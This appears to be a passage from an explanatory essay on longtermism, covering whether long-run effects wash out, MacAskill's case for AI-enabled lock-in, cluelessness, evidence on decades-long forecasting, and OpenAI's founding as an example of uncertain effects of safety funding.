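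His model is more discouraging for people who want to reform institutions or change how a technology is used. He points out that such changes are easier to undo than extinction, and easier for someone else to achieve later. A reform with a half-life of 100 years has an *r* of about 0.007, far above either of the thresholds from his cautious figures. Most reforms of this kind therefore have to be justified by their effects in the first century or two.

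### Why large and lasting effects might be rare

Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that long-run effects should outweigh short-run ones in only a few decisions. Part of his evidence comes from economists who study whether historical events have lasting effects. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but about half a century later they could detect no difference in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

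Some effects may have lasted much longer. Economists have argued that the slave trade still reduces trust in the African regions it hit hardest, and that societies that farmed with ploughs developed a sharper division of labour between men and women. Other researchers dispute some of these findings. Thorstad adds that most of these events also had enormous effects at the time, so they are poor examples of long-run effects that outweigh short-run ones.

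The bombing studies are good evidence about things that tend to return to a trend. A ruined port still has its harbour, and people have the same reasons to live there as before. The studies are weaker evidence about things that have no such reason to return, such as a country's religion or which side won a war. The atomic bombs helped to end the Second World War, but comparing Hiroshima with other Japanese cities cannot measure the effect of that, because the war ended for all of them.

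Thorstad also argues that possible good and bad effects largely cancel out. He calls this washing out too, but it differs from fading because an effect could last forever and still have an expected value close to zero if nobody could tell whether it was good or bad. Rome's destruction of Carthage in 146 BC affected the modern world, but historians still can't say whether it made the world better.

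He borrows a formula from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson to show how much to trust a forecast of this kind. Start from the assumption that an action's long-run effect is as likely to be good as bad, and then suppose that a forecaster predicts a benefit of 100 units. The forecast deserves a weight of

1 / (1 + variance of forecasting errors / variance of true effects)

If forecasting errors are typically as large as the effects, the weight is one half and the expected benefit is 50 units. If the errors are three times as large, the expected benefit is 10 units, and if they are ten times as large, it is about 1. The expected benefit never reaches zero, so a very large predicted effect could still matter.

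People can choose only among the options they have thought of. For example, treating 17 particular children for blindness on particular days might greatly improve the course of history, but no donor could identify those children.

Thorstad accepts that tracking asteroids may be an exception to these doubts about long-run projects. For $70 million, astronomers mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Extinction would be permanent, astronomers are good at predicting orbits, and Congress already knew what it could pay for. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) cites an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. If 100 trillion people are expected to live in the future, that is equivalent to saving 50 million lives at $400 each.

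Thorstad thinks work on AI and engineered diseases is much less like this. Forecasters have little evidence about either, and both belong to large, wealthy industries that even rich donors struggle to influence.

### Could this century's changes last longer?

All of this evidence comes from a past in which no arrangement lasted very long. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green. It rolls about constantly, but if it drops into a hole, it stays there. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the world may soon settle into a lasting state, because AGI would remove many of the causes of past change.

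He says an effect must meet three conditions to avoid the objection that everything washes out. It must be one that could easily not have happened, that is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that changes how good we should expect the future to be, even in the very long run. He calls effects that meet all three *persistent path dependence*.

The extreme case is *lock-in*. MacAskill takes his definition from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which says that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The world can still change after lock-in. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence arrived, its government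 might keep changing for centuries, but the range of likely futures could still have narrowed permanently.

MacAskill describes several ways in which this could happen:

- **Institutions that AI enforces.** A dominant government could train an AI to uphold a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in many places. If the AIs that enforced the constitution began to drift from their purpose, officials could restart the original and have it check them.
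- **Very long lives.** Death has always removed rulers eventually. A ruler who could stop ageing, or leave behind an exact digital copy, might stay in power indefinitely.
- **Designed successors.** Children often reject their parents' values, but people could choose the values of the AIs they create, and perhaps those of their own descendants. A regime would not need to spy on citizens whom it had designed to support it.
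- **Concentrated power.** Foreign rivals have overthrown or reformed many regimes. A single dominant state would have no such rivals, and neither would a group of states that could all defend themselves easily.

Copying makes the storage part easy. Suppose each of three copies of a record has an independent 1% chance of corruption. If officials compare them and follow the majority, the chance that at least two are wrong is 0.03%, and it quickly becomes negligible with more copies.

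Leaders could secure power forever in stages. If their power were secure for ten years, they could use that time to secure it for the next 20, then use those 20 to secure it for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A regime can last indefinitely only if its risk of losing power falls quickly enough. If that risk stays at 10% per stage, the regime has a 48% chance of surviving seven stages, which would take 1,270 years, and it is certain to fail eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. Tarsney's calculations likewise assume a constant rate of nullifying events, while MacAskill expects the sources of disruption to disappear over time.

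MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Suppose the possible values have a standard deviation of 30 points, and so a variance of 900. If 600 remains on average at the end of the century, the other 300 is the variance in the value people will then expect. The square root of 300 is about 17, so this century's events would typically move the expected value of the future up or down by about 17 points.

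That would be an enormous amount for one century to settle, but the estimate is MacAskill's judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. It also doesn't measure how much anyone can steer the outcome, because the variance would fall just as far if luck alone decided who won a struggle for world power.

### Testing the argument

Each part of this argument could fail separately. MacAskill's first premise, that AGI will arrive, is probably the safest. When he wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100, and later AI forecasts have mostly moved earlier.

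AI could hold an institution to a fixed purpose. Finnveden and colleagues think this is more likely than not, given enough time and effort, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give an AI reliable goals. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology altogether. They argue that such stability is feasible, but discuss only briefly whether anyone would choose it.

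Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Sandberg which suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Most dictators lose power before they would die of old age. Longer lives would therefore add much more to a ruler's time in power if loyal AI also prevented coups and revolts.

Critics have a stronger objection to the idea that people will choose their own values. MacAskill expects some zealots to make their beliefs unshakeable, and thinks a preference such as always wanting to obey one's religious teacher would keep people from changing it later. But if people can redesign their minds, rigid minds could lose out to those that can still adapt, as in very fast evolution. People also get bored, and many who look forward to redesigning themselves want to explore and keep changing.

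Which of these happens depends on how large an advantage adaptable minds have. Suppose 1% of adaptable minds fix their values each year and never change back. If adaptable and fixed minds multiply equally fast, 63% of minds have fixed values after a century and more than 99% after five centuries. If adaptable minds multiply two percentage points a year faster, the share with fixed values settles at about half. So self-modification alone doesn't guarantee lock-in. MacAskill's case is much stronger if one group first gains enough power to stop its rivals from multiplying, which makes concentrated power the most important of his mechanisms.

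Distance could also cause change, because settlers around different stars would wait years for each other's messages and their cultures might diverge. MacAskill could accept this, since he thinks that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first may keep them for good. Each culture's share of the universe could then still depend on what happened at the start, even if the cultures themselves changed.

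Even a perfectly stable future might not depend on anyone's choices now. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that most people might come to similar views about what is good if they thought long enough. If so, the final values would be very persistent but would depend little on earlier choices, and changing who reached power first would matter much less.

MacAskill applies the same test to extinction, which many longtermists treat as the one effect that certainly lasts. He thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at about 50%. If these other civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears. Anyone who thinks it matters more must believe that a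 human future would be better than theirs, and sceptics say nobody can make that kind of judgement about the quality of the distant future.

### Not knowing which way an effect will go

If effects could last a very long time, it is more important to know whether they would be good. Philosophers call the worry that we don't know this *cluelessness*. James Lenman set it out in 2000, and Hilary Greaves developed it in 2016.

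Some of our ignorance about distant effects seems harmless. If you stop a stranger to ask for directions, you may change when that person later conceives a child, and so which child is born. Centuries later, the people alive might be almost entirely different from those who would have lived otherwise. One of them could be a tyrant, but so could one of the people who would otherwise have been born. You have no reason to think either is more likely, so the possibilities plausibly cancel out and you can decide by the effects you do foresee. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness.

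Complex cluelessness arises when there are systematic reasons to expect both good and bad effects from an action, and no clear way to weigh them. Giving out bed nets prevents deaths from malaria, but it also changes population size, economic growth and government health spending, and each of those has further effects that might be good or bad. There are real reasons to expect each of these effects, so they don't cancel in the way the effects of the stranger's descendants do.

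Suppose the long-run effects of a policy are worth either +20 or −10. The policy is worthwhile if the chance of the good outcome is above one third. If the evidence is compatible with any chance between 20% and 60%, it doesn't determine whether to adopt the policy. Assigning 40% because it is the middle of the range would produce a definite answer but add no information. In his calculations, Tarsney sets this difficulty aside by assuming that a rational person can give a precise probability to every relevant possibility.

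Attempts to steer technology often produce complex cluelessness, in which there are reasons to expect both good and bad effects but it is unclear which are larger. A year's pause in AI development gives researchers more time to make systems safe, but it may also hand the lead to a less careful rival. Whether the pause does more good than harm depends on how large each effect is.

Greaves doesn't conclude that we are clueless about everything. Thorstad suggests that everyday decisions may avoid the problem because, if the expected long-run effects of most actions are small, people can decide by the short-run effects they understand. This helps much more with choosing breakfast than with deciding how a government should treat AI.

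### How good are forecasts over decades?

Researchers have little evidence about how well anyone can predict events decades ahead. In *How feasible is long range forecasting* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy and found it hard to learn much from them, because many were too vague to check and few gave a probability. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody still collects the statistic it refers to. Tarsney cites one analysis in which long-range technology forecasts did worse than random guesses.

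The best test so far began by accident. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and educated non-specialists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

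Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than non-specialists, but they had no advantage in predicting changes to borders. Accuracy declined on both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, and it declined faster for borders, where specialists had shown no advantage over shorter periods. Foresight over 25 years is therefore possible on some subjects, and a good record over five years suggests which ones.

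Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Each kind of change had to happen in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, so someone who always predicted no change would have been right at least three-quarters of the time. The samples were small and the forecasters were in a hurry. The researchers wrote that, given these weaknesses, it was surprising they had found anything worth reporting.

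The experts' measured advantage also depends on which events occurred. It grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had obtained a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

Long-range forecasters can also go wrong by underestimating how risk accumulates over time. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance in the next five years should give it 36% over ten years and 67% over 25, if the yearly risk stays the same. People often raise their estimates far too little as the period gets longer, perhaps because they are judging how dangerous a country seems, which doesn't depend on the deadline.

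Steering a trend takes more than this kind of skill. Predicting how a particular treaty would change the chance that Pakistan tests a bomb is harder than predicting whether it will test one, and predicting whether the treaty will have made the world better a century later is harder still. Thorstad knows of no studies that test forecasts over centuries outside a few narrow sciences.

### When an attempt to make AI safer may have sped it up

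OpenAI's history shows how hard it can be to judge the direction of an effect, even a few years later. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, saying they wanted advanced AI to benefit everyone. Some of them feared Google would otherwise control the technology. According to Thorstad, effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good they can) put at least $30 million and much work into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. As late as 2021, Greaves and colleagues cited its research as an example of work that could improve the long-run future.

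By then OpenAI had created a for-profit arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, and Google announced a competing chatbot within about three months. A year later OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had voted against him left. Thorstad reports that many longtermists had come to think the company was not a strong advocate for safety. He suggests their money may have helped build a company that will develop dangerous systems.

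OpenAI quite likely made AI arrive sooner. It showed that language models kept improving as they got larger, and ChatGPT's success brought in investors and rivals. But Google's researchers published the design behind all these models in 2017, and Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. Someone else would probably have released a similar product eventually, perhaps within a few years. The donors contributed even less to any speed-up, since their $30 million was very little compared with what Microsoft invested.

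It is much harder to say whether OpenAI made AI more dangerous. Its researchers helped develop a method of training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, which made models more obedient and less offensive, and therefore much easier to sell. Some of its safety researchers left to found Anthropic, which became a more cautious developer but also another competitor. OpenAI paused its training in 2026, which another company in its place might not have done.

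A donor in 2017 might have thought that supporting a careful laboratory had a 60% chance of lowering the risk of disaster by 1 percentage point and a 40% chance of starting a race that raised it by 1.5 points. On those estimates, the expected change in risk is zero. If the 60% estimate is off by a few points, the donation lowers or raises the expected risk depending on the direction of the error, and nothing in the record of long-range forecasting suggests that people can estimate such chances that precisely.

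The same problem arises with government policy. Thorstad notes that longtermists lobbied for limits on American chip exports to China, which may have worsened relations between the two countries most able to slow AI development together.

### Acting without knowing the direction

People who accept all this can still look for *robust* actions, which seem good under many different views of the future. Better detection of new diseases, for example, helps whether the next pandemic comes from a laboratory or a farm, and whether or not we care about people a million years from now. But an action may seem robust only because nobody has thought of how it could fail. In 2015, for example, many careful people would have said that a non-profit laboratory devoted to safe AI was a robust bet.

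Another approach is to take steps that people can reverse. Suppose a permanent rule is equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm every year for a century, so its expected value is zero. If legislators instead review the rule after ten years and repeal it if it is doing harm, the expected value is

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45

This assumes that ten years is long enough to see the rule's effects, and that the people who benefit from a bad rule won't manage to keep it. Making a rule easy to repeal also makes it less likely to last if it turns out to be good, because its opponents can easily repeal it too.

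Greaves and colleagues suggest that if we don't yet know which long-run projects are worth funding, the best thing to fund may be research into that question. Suppose a project is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, so that going ahead without further research does no good on average. If a study costing 1 unit would reveal which it would do, people could go ahead only in the good case, for an average gain of 5 − 1 = 4 units. A study that was right only 75% of the time would still produce an average gain of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 units.

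They also suggest saving money in a fund that pays out when a good opportunity appears, since both the fund and our knowledge should grow in the meantime. Jakob points to a difficulty, using an example from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. ScotsCare, a charity for Scots in London, was founded when they were poor and faced discrimination. It still helps them, although its founders would probably now prefer it to help someone else.

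Waiting also risks missing the opportunity. A fund that earns 5% a year is 2.65 times as large after 20 years. If there is a 3% chance each year that the future becomes locked in or the opportunity to act disappears in some other way, the money has a 54% chance of still being useful after 20 years, so waiting multiplies its expected effect by about 1.4. If the yearly chance is 6%, waiting multiplies the effect by about 0.8, and spending the money now would be better. Someone who shares MacAskill's view of this century therefore has less time to find out which way to push.
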